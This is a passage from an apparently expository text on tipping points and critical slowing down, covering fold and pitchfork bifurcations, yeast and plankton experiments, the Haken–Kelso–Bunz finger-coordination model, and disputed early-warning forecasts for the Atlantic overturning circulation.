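The limits of the integral are infinite because the starting point hardly affects the result, as long as it is well to the left of the ghost. When the valley's tilt is 0.01 beyond the fold, the ball stays near where the hollow was for more than 20 units of time. In the untilted valley, by comparison, a small displacement halves in 0.35 units.

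The same formula gives the mean survival time of chaotic transients in the logistic map, but there the time of each escape is unpredictable. Without noise, passage through a ghost takes the same time on every run from the same starting point, and the state drifts steadily in one direction. The system would appear to be at rest unless the measurement were precise enough to detect the drift.

Ghosts also appear in rate-induced tipping. In the moving frame of the first example, $r - \mu$ takes the place of $\beta$. With $\mu = 1$ and $r = 1.01$, the state seems to follow its attractor at a fixed distance for about 30 units of time, and $\lambda$ has to change by almost 30 before the state is lost. In a shorter trial at this rate, the state would appear to track its attractor successfully.

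As with the overharvested population, an operator can reverse the change if the correction comes early enough. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the operator resets it to $-0.01$. The state recovers only if it has not yet passed the restored unstable equilibrium at $0.1$, which it reaches about 24 time units into the 31-unit passage.

### When stability was lost

The parameter value at which a system departs can therefore differ from the value at which its attractor lost stability, and in rate-induced tipping the attractor never loses stability. One way to tell these cases apart is to repeat the change, stop the parameter before the departure and observe what the system does.

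Watching a system without disturbing it may take a long time to reveal that its equilibrium has become unstable. If the pitchfork sweep with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ stops at $p = 0.5$, the state is about $5\times10^{-18}$ from the unstable equilibrium and takes about 80 time units to leave. A push of 0.01 shortens this to about 9 units. If the equilibrium were still stable, the displacement caused by the push would shrink.

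Stopping the parameter would not expose rate-induced tipping in this way, because it removes the cause. If the state had not yet crossed the basin boundary, it would catch up with its attractor and then recover normally from small pushes. To detect this kind of tipping, an experimenter has to vary how fast the parameter changes while keeping its path the same.

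## Slower recovery as a warning sign, in theory and in controlled experiments

If a system returns to an equilibrium after a small push, the equilibrium still attracts nearby states, and a faster return means a stronger attraction. The return slows as the system approaches a local bifurcation, an effect physicists and ecologists call *critical slowing down*. If a system's effective goal is about to vanish through such a bifurcation, repeated pushes could reveal the weakening attraction while the system still returns every time.

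### Recovery near a fold

Write the fold as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu - x^2.$$

The fold is at $\mu = 0$. For positive $\mu$ the eigenvalue at the stable equilibrium, $x = \sqrt\mu$, is $-2\sqrt\mu$, so a small displacement shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, with recovery rate

$$k = 2\sqrt\mu.$$

At $\mu = 0.25$ the recovery rate is 1, and a displacement halves in about 0.7 units of time. At $\mu = 0.0025$ the rate is 0.1, and halving takes about 7 units. Because the rate depends on the square root of $\mu$, much of the slowing comes late. If $\mu$ falls steadily from 0.25, the rate is still half its original value when $\mu$ is three quarters of the way to zero.

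Recovery also slows before bifurcations other than folds. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* describes this as mathematically established for bifurcations in which an eigenvalue reaches zero, including the transcritical and the pitchfork. Recovery slows before a Hopf bifurcation too, whether the loss of stability is soft or hard, because the real part of the critical pair of eigenvalues goes to zero. In the transcritical example $\dot x = px - x^2$, the recovery rate for positive $p$ is $p$, so it falls linearly, whereas near a fold it falls as a square root. An experimenter who knew the parameter and measured the recovery rate $k$ precisely could use that difference to tell the two bifurcations apart. Slower recovery alone does not show whether the coming change will be a jump or gradual.

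### Fluctuations as a substitute for pushes

Often nobody can push the system, but natural disturbances do so all the time. Suppose that an observer measures the displacement $u$ once per unit of time, and that fresh disturbances add an independent random amount $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ between measurements. Then

$$u_{t+1} = e^{-k}u_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The *autocorrelation*, here the correlation between one measurement and the next, is $e^{-k}$. The variance $V$ settles where the remainder of the old fluctuations plus the new disturbance equals the total, so $V = e^{-2k}V + \sigma^2$ and

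$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - e^{-2k}}.$$

| $\mu$ | Recovery rate $k$ | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.16 $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.03 $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.52 $\sigma^2$ |

(If the noise acts continuously with strength $s$, the variance is $s^2/2k$, and it rises tenfold over the same range.)

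The variance depends on two unknowns, the recovery rate $k$ and the size of the disturbances, so doubling their size quadruples the variance even if $k$ stays the same. The autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the disturbances, but it rises if they become more persistent. Deliberately pushing the system and timing its recovery avoids both problems because it measures $k$ directly.

### When the signal can fail

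The formulas assume that the parameter hardly moves while the system recovers. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) states this as an ordering of three time scales, in which the disturbances fade much faster than the system recovers, and the system recovers much faster than the parameter changes. Near a fold the recovery time grows without limit, so a parameter changing at any steady speed eventually violates the second condition. If $\mu$ falls at speed $\varepsilon$, this happens when $k$ is of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Rate-induced tipping can occur without any slowing of recovery, as in the earlier example where both equilibria moved together and the eigenvalue stayed constant.

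The noise also has to be small. In the fold's normal form the distance between the two equilibria is $2\sqrt\mu$, which equals $k$, so the basin's edge comes closer as recovery slows. With continuous noise of strength $s$, the standard estimate of the average wait before noise carries the state over the edge is

$$\frac{2\pi}{k}\exp\left(\frac{k^3}{3s^2}\right).$$

For $s = 0.1$, the wait before the system leaves is about $2\times10^{15}$ units at $k = 1$ but only about 800 at $k = 0.5$, where the autocorrelation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.61. An observer needs about 100 measurements at each value of $k$ to distinguish these autocorrelations at two standard errors. Under stronger noise, the system may leave before the observer has collected that many.

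The choice of measurement matters just as much. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen combine a fold in one direction of a many-dimensional system with steady fluctuations in a direction at right angles to it. The instrument records a mixture of the two, and its variance is

$$\frac{s_X^2}{4\sqrt\mu} + \frac{s_Y^2}{2\beta}.$$

Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the strengths of the noise that reaches the instrument from the weakening and the stable direction, and $\beta$ is the recovery rate in the stable one. The first term grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero, so a signal eventually appears unless the instrument records only the stable direction, but it can appear very late. With $\beta = 1$ and a baseline at $\mu = 0.5$, the variance is 50% above its baseline at $\mu \approx 0.22$ if the instrument records only the weakening direction, and at $\mu \approx 0.10$ if the two noise strengths are equal. If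 $s_Y$ is ten times $s_X$, the same rise comes at $\mu \approx 0.0001$, which is 99.98% of the way from the baseline to the fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that an observer who mistakes the mixture for the weakening direction will overestimate the distance to the fold.

Some quantities stay constant as the fold approaches, even when they belong to the weakening direction. For an object with inertia, the variance of the position grows but the variance of the velocity stays fixed. The average height of the ball in honey also stays fixed. Near the floor of the hollow its height is about $ku^2/2$, and since $u$ has variance $s^2/2k$, the average height is $s^2/4$ for any $k$. The loss of a neural network under gradient descent corresponds to this height. If the training noise were constant, the average loss could stay level while one direction in weight space lost its stability.

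Recovery can also speed up before a collapse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a hollow that becomes narrower but not shallower. Halving its width makes the walls steeper, so the recovery rate quadruples and the variance falls to a quarter. But the edge is also closer, and noise carries the state out four times sooner. They simulated a population that depends on cooperation and is losing territory to a competitor. The variance and the autocorrelation both fell by more than half, which under the usual theory would mean growing stability, yet none of the 5,000 simulated populations survived past 871 units of time. Noise caused these collapses without any bifurcation. Titus and colleagues acknowledge that the same drop would be a false alarm if the hollow were also getting deeper, and that the signals could cancel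 out if the hollow narrowed and flattened together.

### Yeast populations near a measured fold

Researchers can test whether slowing appears in a living system through experiments in which they control the parameter. The most complete of these experiments used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds its neighbors as well as itself. Growth per cell is about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) moved a small fraction of each population to fresh medium every day. At a dilution factor of 750, they transferred one cell in 750, so the dilution factor acts as a death rate.

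The researchers first mapped the bifurcation diagram by starting populations at many densities under eight dilution factors and looking for densities that stayed the same from one day to the next. At a factor of 250, the populations always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, there was also an unstable density, below which a population died out. The two densities approached each other as dilution increased, and beyond the fold every population collapsed. The researchers then tested the width of the basin by exposing populations to salt for one day. Populations at low dilution recovered, while those at higher dilution went extinct.

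To measure the warning signs, the researchers followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days after they had settled. As the fold approached, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean fell. Both began to climb near a dilution factor of 1,000. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long fluctuations stay correlated, rose from less than two days to more than a week. By the formula above, an increase from two days to seven would raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.6, which roughly agrees with the measured increase. The time to return to the stable density also lengthened. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, showed no systematic trend, although theorists had earlier proposed it as a warning sign.

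This is strong evidence for the effect, because Dai and colleagues located the fold independently of the warning signals. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced the indicators from the same data. But each population was kept at a fixed dilution factor, and the statistics came from dozens of populations grown in parallel, whereas someone monitoring a lake or a climate has only one system, with a parameter that is changing.

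The exact threshold is uncertain even in a controlled experiment. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that yeast persisted at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and estimates the tipping point at about 1,505 by fitting a growth model. The slow recovery that warns of a tipping point also makes measurements between those values difficult, because it takes a long time to see whether a slowly recovering population is stable.

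### Cyanobacteria under strong light

Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic microbes that are damaged by light that is too strong. Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, explain how this produces a tipping point. A dense population shades itself and can live under light that would kill a sparse one. Past a critical light intensity, the shade is no longer enough and growth falls. The population then thins and casts less shade, which reduces growth further.

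In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues used this feedback to bring a laboratory population to its critical light level, disturbing it slightly along the way. The population recovered more slowly as the tipping point came closer, over a wide range of conditions, and the autocorrelation of its small natural fluctuations rose. The study therefore tests both the direct measurement of recovery after a disturbance and the use of natural fluctuations as a statistical substitute. Veraart and colleagues hold that random variation rules out predicting when a transition will come, and suggest using the indicators to rank systems broadly from resilient to fragile.

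Two later results show the limits of using recovery measurements to predict collapse in the same organisms. In the model of van der Bolt and van Nes, with realistic values for a laboratory culture, light can rise from 100 to 800 micromoles of photons per square meter per second without causing a collapse if it rises slowly. Above a critical rate of about 50 of these units a day, the cells cannot multiply fast enough to shade one another, and the population collapses even though the light never passes the fold. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* reports that the cyanobacteria adapted physiologically to strong light, departed from the theoretical prediction, and avoided extinction. Extrapolating from slowing recovery to a collapse date assumes that the threshold stays fixed, which is doubtful for any system that adjusts to its conditions.

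### Water fleas and a gradual extinction

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept replicate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, some in constant conditions and others in conditions that gradually worsened. Four statistical indicators showed evidence of the approaching transition as early as 110 days (about eight generations) before it occurred. The populations in constant conditions showed no such pattern.

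The controls ruled out coincidence and also provided a baseline for comparison. Populations were still changing for other reasons when the deterioration began, and Drake and Griffen found that indicators worked less well when they used only the deteriorating populations. Combining several indicators improved the predictions.

These populations passed through a transcritical bifurcation, in which the stable population size shrinks continuously to zero instead of disappearing while still above zero. Dai and colleagues class the transition as noncatastrophic for that reason, and point out that the experimenters did not locate the tipping point directly. The experiment is good evidence of slowing before a bifurcation. It also illustrates the ambiguity in the theory, since indicators that precede a sudden collapse in yeast preceded a gradual decline here.

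### A lake with an unknown mechanism

The largest of the forced transitions took place in Peter Lake in Michigan, where small plankton-eating fish dominated the food web. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) set out to make a predator, the largemouth bass, dominant instead. The lake held about 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches in June and July 2009, and the bass then produced about 1,280 young. Neighboring Paul Lake, which bass already dominated, served as the reference. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish, masses of animal plankton and concentrations of chlorophyll, a measure of algae.

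The team measured chlorophyll every day and computed the indicators over the preceding 28 days. In Peter Lake, the manipulated lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The estimated return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, more than a year before the transition was complete, and again in 2010 until late July. Paul Lake had the same weather but did not show these signals, so a regional cause is unlikely. A test for nonlinear dynamics rejected the hypothesis of linearity in Peter Lake ($p = 0.011$) but not in Paul Lake ($p = 0.184$).

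Carpenter and colleagues describe the signals as appearing while the transition was under way, so the warning came early only relative to the end of the change. They did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have reversed the transition. They also state that the precise mechanism is unknown, but they consider the indicators useful anyway. The indicators did show that something was changing, under conditions that the team had designed to favor detection.

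They are much weaker evidence of a fold. The researchers expected the growing number of bass to set off cycles of algae and the animals that graze on them, and chlorophyll did oscillate strongly in 2009 and 2010. An oscillation raises the variance whether or not recovery has slowed. It can also produce high autocorrelation, the other main indicator. A steady cycle with a period of 20 days, measured daily, has an autocorrelation of about 0.95, which the method would convert into a return rate of 0.05. To distinguish slow recovery from a slow cycle, the researchers would have had to disturb the algae slightly and time their return.

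## Finger-coordination experiments and the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model

People who move both index fingers back and forth at an increasing pace can switch suddenly from one pattern of movement to another. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this change with a short equation. Researchers have tested the change's warning signs by pushing the fingers, a kind of test that nobody ran on the algae in Peter Lake. Because the movement is voluntary, experimenters can also study what happens when a person tries to keep a pattern that is losing its stability.

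### The switch from alternation to symmetry

Most people can produce two patterns without training. In *symmetry*, the fingers move inward together, then outward. In *alternation*, both move left, then both move right, so one finger bends while the other straightens. The phase difference $\phi$ measures how far one finger is behind the other in its cycle. It is 0° in symmetry and 180° ($\pi$ radians) in alternation.

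The psychologist J. A. Scott Kelso reported the switch in 1981 and 1984. *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* describes a version with the wrists, in which participants began alternating slowly and gradually sped up. At a critical speed, alternation broke down and symmetry quickly replaced it. In *The motionable mind* (2025), Kelso lists four findings from the original experiments, in which participants were told not to resist any change they felt coming. At a slow pace, people can keep up either pattern, depending on how they start. As the pace rises, people who started in alternation switch to symmetry, but those who started in symmetry do not switch. When the pace falls again, people who have switched stay in symmetry.

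The switch comes at a moderate speed. In a 1987 experiment with a metronome, five participants switched at average paces between 2.02 and 2.56 cycles per second (Hz). In the lecture *Timing and coordination*, Schöner explains that fingers are a good choice because they have no mechanical link to each other and their maximum speed plays no part, so the instability must come from the nervous system.

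### The equation

In 1985 Kelso, the physicist Hermann Haken and H. Bunz published a model of the switch, now known as the HKB model. Two requirements nearly determine its form. The rule for $\phi$ must repeat every 360°, and if the hands are interchangeable, reversing the sign of $\phi$ must reverse the sign of its rate of change. Only sine terms satisfy both. A single term, $-a\sin\phi$ with positive $a$, makes symmetry the only attractor. The next one can make alternation an attractor too:

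$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

The eigenvalue is $-(a+4b)$ at symmetry and $a-4b$ at alternation. With $a$ and $b$ positive, symmetry is always stable, while alternation is stable only if $b/a$ exceeds 1/4. In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) take $b/a$ to be proportional to the duration of a cycle, so the ratio falls as the movement speeds up. While alternation is stable, two unstable equilibria, where $\cos\phi = -a/(4b)$, bound its basin of attraction.

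For a person whose critical pace is 2.4 Hz, with $a$ fixed at 1, the equation gives these values:

| Pace (Hz) | $b/a$ | Recovery rate in alternation | Distance from alternation to basin edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 60° |
| 1.6 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 48° |
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 34° |
| 2.3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 17° |
| 2.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0° |

To see what kind of bifurcation this is, write $\phi = \pi + u$ and expand for small $u$:

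$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a-4b)\,u + \frac{16b-a}{6}\,u^3 + \dots$$

At the threshold $a = 4b$, the cubic coefficient is $2b$, which is positive, so the bifurcation is a subcritical pitchfork and the loss of stability is hard. The two unstable equilibria merge with alternation, leaving no stable state nearby, so $\phi$ moves all the way to symmetry.

The same equation explains why the fingers don't return to alternating when the pace slows. Alternation becomes stable again, but symmetric movement never stops being stable, so the fingers stay in it. *Coordination Dynamics*, a review of the model's later history, instead describes the hysteresis as two different critical frequencies, one for a rising pace and one for a falling pace. That would require a second bifurcation, which the basic equation does not have.

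### Recovery from pushes, and switches that come early

The switch is weak evidence for the model because Haken, Kelso and Bunz built the model to reproduce it, as *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* makes clear. Slower recovery and wider fluctuations before the switch are better tests.

J. P. Scholz, Kelso and Schöner measured recovery in the 1987 experiment, and Schöner reproduces their results. The researchers displaced one finger with a brief pulse of force, ten times at each of nine paces, and timed how long $\phi$ took to return to its earlier average. Except at the slowest paces, recovery took longer in alternation than in symmetry. As the switch approached, recovery time increased in alternation but stayed the same or decreased in symmetry. This contrast was statistically significant for four of the five participants, and the fifth recovered much more slowly in alternation just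 before switching. In the equation, $a$ is half the difference between the two recovery rates. Because that difference grew with the pace, $a$ must too, so the table's fixed value is a simplification.

The two recovery times also show how close the attractor was to disappearing. At the last pace before the switch, $a/4b$ was only about 0.39, and the bifurcation is at 1. The model predicts that $\phi$ there fluctuates 1.5 times as widely in alternation as in symmetry. The researchers found no statistically significant growth in fluctuations at that pace. In the same team's 1986 experiment, where fluctuations did grow, $a/4b$ had reached about 0.64 and the ratio was 2.13.

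People switched this early because random fluctuations can carry $\phi$ out of a shrinking basin while alternation is still stable. The estimates imply an average wait for such a crossing of 13.0 seconds at the last pace before the switch and 5.35 seconds at the critical point. Each pace lasted 10 seconds, so people switched at about the pace where the average wait became shorter than that. In the earlier experiments each pace lasted only 4 seconds, which left less time for a chance crossing and let people get closer to the critical point before switching.

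Many of these switches are therefore probably noise-induced, although the approaching bifurcation first shrinks the basin enough for noise to push the system out. The experiments are strong evidence that alternation loses stability as the pace rises, but the pitchfork's location comes only from extrapolating the model.

### Revisions of the model

The bifurcation is an exact pitchfork only if the two hands are interchangeable. If they have different natural speeds, the equation gains a constant term $\Delta\omega$, which shifts alternation away from 180°. Alternation then disappears in a fold and, as Dechaux and colleagues note, at a slower pace. With $a = 1$ and $\Delta\omega = 0.1$, it disappears at $b \approx 0.34$ instead of 0.25, when the fingers are about 24° away from exact alternation.

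The equation also leaves out how far the fingers move. Haken, Kelso and Bunz derived it from two coupled oscillators by assuming that the size of the movements changes slowly. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, point out that all earlier studies relied on such approximations, and analyze the full four-variable system. Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, find that at biologically realistic settings the full system produces much behavior that no experiment has shown, so either people can move in ways that nobody has yet recorded or the model allows movements that people cannot make.

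Signals between the limbs also take time to arrive. *Effects of time-delay in a model of intra- and inter-personal motor coordination* (Słowiński, Tsaneva-Atanasova and Krauskopf, 2015) adds a delay to the coupling and finds that both patterns are stable together over a much larger range when the natural speeds differ. *The effects of delay on the HKB model of human motor coordination* (2022) also finds quasi-periodic motion, which combines two rhythms and never exactly repeats. Jirsa and colleagues (2000) point out that Kelso's original participants set their own pace, and that the usual equation does not distinguish this from following a metronome, even though a metronome can itself change the patterns.

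These revisions affect where alternation disappears and what else the fingers might do, but keep the two basic patterns. *Movement coordination* (2009) says the original model is probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement.

Researchers also disagree about what $\phi$ describes. Symmetric movements usually use the same muscles in both hands at once, so people may prefer them because of how the nervous system pairs muscles. Carson, Goodman and colleagues (1995) found the same signs of lost stability in movements of several joints, but there the direction of movement in space, not the pairing of muscles, determined which patterns were stable. Schöner draws a similar conclusion from a 2001 experiment by Mechsner and colleagues and places the coupling in the central nervous system.

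### Switching on purpose and holding on

Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement*, asked four people to change pattern deliberately when they heard a tone. Going from symmetry to alternation took about twice as long as going the other way. The researchers represented the intention as an extra term that attracts $\phi$ to the intended value $\psi$:

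$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin2\phi - c\sin(\phi-\psi).$$

They took $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and the noise level from earlier experiments, and set $c = 10$ to give switching times of roughly the right length. The model's average switching time was then 0.85 seconds from symmetry to alternation and 0.41 seconds the other way. The researchers had not fitted this difference between the two directions, so it is a success for the model. Switching from symmetry is slower because, once the intention has made the current pattern unstable, a displacement grows at a rate of 7 from symmetry but 9 from alternation. The fluctuations around symmetry are also smaller, so $\phi$ starts closer to the point it has to leave.

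The same term can represent an intention to keep alternating. With $\psi = \pi$, alternation remains stable as long as $b/a$ exceeds $\tfrac14(1 - c/a)$. If $c$ is half of $a$, the critical pace doubles, and if $c$ exceeds $a$, alternation is stable at any pace.

Dechaux and colleagues tested this by raising a metronome's rate from 1 to 3 Hz and telling participants either to let the pattern change or to maintain it. Of the eight people they analyzed, three kept alternating under both instructions. The other five switched at rates between 1.50 and 2.25 Hz when told to let the pattern change. When told to maintain it, three of these five did not switch, and two switched at higher rates, one at 2.25 Hz instead of 1.75 Hz and the other at 2.50 Hz instead of 1.50 Hz. Everyone was told to maintain the pattern only after the trials in which they let it change, so practice may have contributed.

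Holding on made alternation less steady at high paces. This was unexpected because Kelso had suggested a year earlier that people can intentionally reduce their fluctuations, and that a change in noise might explain the effect of intention without an extra term. Dechaux and colleagues conclude that holding on both adds a stabilizing term and increases the noise. Their evidence for the increase in noise is indirect because they inferred it from the spread of $\phi$, without pushing the fingers to measure stability separately.

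They also take the result as evidence against theories in which the brain selects a motor program and corrects errors in carrying it out, because under those theories trying harder should reduce the errors. This inference goes too far, because a controller that acts with a delay can overcorrect and increase the errors it is meant to remove, much as the ball kept overshooting the valley floor when its step size was too large.

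### Practice creates an attractor

Intentions change the landscape for seconds or minutes, but practice can change it for longer. In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) had five people practice a normally unstable phase difference of 90° at 1.75 Hz for five days. They also mapped each person's attractors several times a day. Two flashing lights specified phase differences from 0° to 180° in steps of 15°, and participants tried to match each one without feedback.

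By the last day, 90° had become an attractor. Participants performed it steadily, and when the lights specified a nearby phase difference, their fingers drifted toward 90°. A week later the map had not changed significantly. Participants reached this result in different ways. One began with attractors only at 0° and 180° and gained a new one at 90°, a qualitative change. Another already had an attractor near 115°, and practice moved it to 90°. A third participant jumped between 90° and 180° during early trials, staying at each for four or five seconds.

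Zanone and Kelso also report that practice weakened alternation, the pattern at 180°. Performance became erratic when the required phase difference was above 120°, and in some participants the attractor at 180° nearly disappeared. But across the group, variability near 180° did not change significantly, so the evidence for this weakening is less secure than the evidence for the new attractor at 90°.

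The new attractor extends to limbs that did not practice. In *Coordination Dynamics of Learning and Transfer Across Different Effector Systems* (2002), Kelso and Zanone report that people who learned a new phase difference with their arms could also produce it with their legs, and vice versa. The training also changed the untrained limbs' preferred patterns.

### A goal or a means

At a slow pace, alternation is an effective goal because the fingers return to it after a push. Whether the person is also trying to alternate depends on the instruction. People who were letting go had to follow the metronome in whatever pattern came. In the experiment of Dechaux and colleagues, their fingers moved on average about 3.5% faster than the metronome, and both fingers kept the same frequency. Alternation was a means for these people, and they could continue the task after losing it. The effective goal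 would appear to have changed to an observer who recorded only $\phi$, but not to one who recorded only the pace.

The two participants who eventually lost the alternating pattern had been told to keep it throughout. The simplest explanation is that they still intended to alternate but became unable to. These experiments therefore show a pattern of behavior losing stability while the person's aim stays the same, not a bifurcation in the aim.

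A result from preliminary testing comes closer to that. People who first had to hold on found it extremely difficult to let go afterward, and none of them switched cleanly to symmetry, so Dechaux and colleagues fixed the order of the trials. The earlier aim seems to have persisted after the instruction changed. To test whether a bifurcation is involved, an experimenter would have to vary something like the amount of practice at holding on and look for a critical amount beyond which people can no longer let go.

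## Early warnings in records of natural systems

Researchers cannot disturb the Atlantic Ocean and time its recovery, as experimenters did with people's fingers, so they look for critical slowing down in natural fluctuations. In natural systems, they often do not know what the parameter is and have to infer whether a bifurcation lies ahead. Critical slowing down has proved a much less reliable warning in these systems than in yeast.

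### From a record to a warning

Researchers first subtract the slow trend and any seasonal cycle, because a trend alone would raise both the variance and the autocorrelation. They then slide a window along the remaining fluctuations, compute these two indicators at each position, and test for a rise. The test often uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the indicator always increases, −1 if it always decreases and near 0 if it has no overall direction. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so long rises can occur by chance. Careful researchers therefore compare $\tau$ with its values in artificial records that have similar statistics but no approaching transition.

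A longer window reduces the error in the variance estimate but blurs the change in variance over time. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) derive a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(kT)}$ for recovery rate $k$ and window length $T$. A window 50 times as long as the recovery time $1/k$ gives the variance to within about 20%. If recovery becomes four times slower, the error doubles, so the estimate gets worse as the signal grows.

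### A dated forecast for the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt makes the northern water denser and helps it sink, so the circulation partly sustains itself. Fresh water from rain and melting ice could weaken the sinking and so reduce the supply of salt. In many models, this feedback allows both a strong and a weak circulation to be stable.

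Continuous direct measurements of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation began only in 2004. A 2025 review, *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability*, cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements. The circulation's stability is even harder to measure. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

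Researchers therefore use *fingerprints*, longer records of surface temperature or salinity that should follow the circulation's strength. The most common is the temperature of the ocean south of Greenland relative to a wider average, because a weaker circulation would bring less heat there. In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported signs of declining stability in eight fingerprints.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen went further and estimated a date. They took sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average anomaly from the anomaly south of Greenland. Around 1970, the variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows rose above the range expected of a stable circulation, and they stayed above it. To estimate the date, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold and that the unknown parameter is moving toward the fold at a constant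 speed. Under these assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero at the fold. Their fit put the fold in 2057, with a 95% confidence interval of 2034 to 2128 in the preprint.

That interval assumes that the bifurcation is a fold. Suppose the recovery rate has fallen by a fifth in 50 years. If a fold lies ahead, the rate will reach zero about 89 years later. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the rate itself falls linearly, so it would reach zero after another 200 years. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that in several simple models of the Atlantic, the present state loses stability at a subcritical Hopf bifurcation before reaching the fold.

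The assumption of slow change is also doubtful. Greenhouse gas concentrations are rising quickly compared with the response of the deep ocean, so the circulation may be far from the equilibrium whose stability the indicators are meant to measure. It could also undergo rate-induced tipping before it reaches any bifurcation. Lohmann adds that slower recovery does not show which state the system will enter next. In one simple model, for example, sinking can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another.

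### Fingerprints and the dispute in 2026

Boers also co-wrote a study that casts doubt on the usual fingerprints. In *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues (2026) tested them in five climate models, where the true strength of the circulation is known. The fingerprints did not reproduce the changes in the circulation's recovery rate. They also responded to the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland that may have a tipping point of its own.

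The team then trained a statistical model on temperature and salinity across the whole Atlantic to estimate the circulation's strength. This worked much better, but even an accurate estimate of strength can be a poor indicator of stability. In simulations of 1850 to 2014 with one climate model, the estimated and true strength had a correlation of 0.89, but their recovery rates had a correlation of only 0.18. When applied to observed temperatures, the new fingerprints do not confirm the substantial recent weakening that older ones suggested. Emirzade and colleagues stress that the new fingerprints do not rule out a loss of stability either.

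Other researchers look for physical precursors. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical indicators depended on which stretch of the record they analyzed. They propose tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, and conclude from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is heading toward tipping. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Both simulations caused the collapse by adding fresh water, which may not represent what warming does.

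*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the climate warms, but that the record of direct measurements is still too short to isolate a human-caused decline. They also agreed that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose", partly because of false alarms. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened, whether the cool patch south of Greenland is a reliable sign of weakening, and whether realistic warming could tip the circulation.

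Recent studies disagree. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) used machine learning on surface temperature and salinity and again predicted a transition before mid-century, but its data may have the same faults as the similar data used earlier. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) notes that none of the climate models behind the latest international assessment shows an abrupt collapse this century. The 2057 estimate holds only if the transition is a fold, the system approaches it steadily and the fingerprint tracks the circulation faithfully, and the evidence establishes none of these conditions.

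### Lakes, seizures and beehives

Researchers can test the indicators on many transitions in lakes, patients and beehives because there are so many of each. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few critical transitions, and most indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analyzed long brain recordings from 28 people and found no such slowing before 105 seizures.

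*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes an apparent success in which lake sediments recorded years of flickering between clear and turbid water before a lasting shift to turbid water. A flickering system is already moving in and out of the other state, so this signal differs from slow recovery within one basin.

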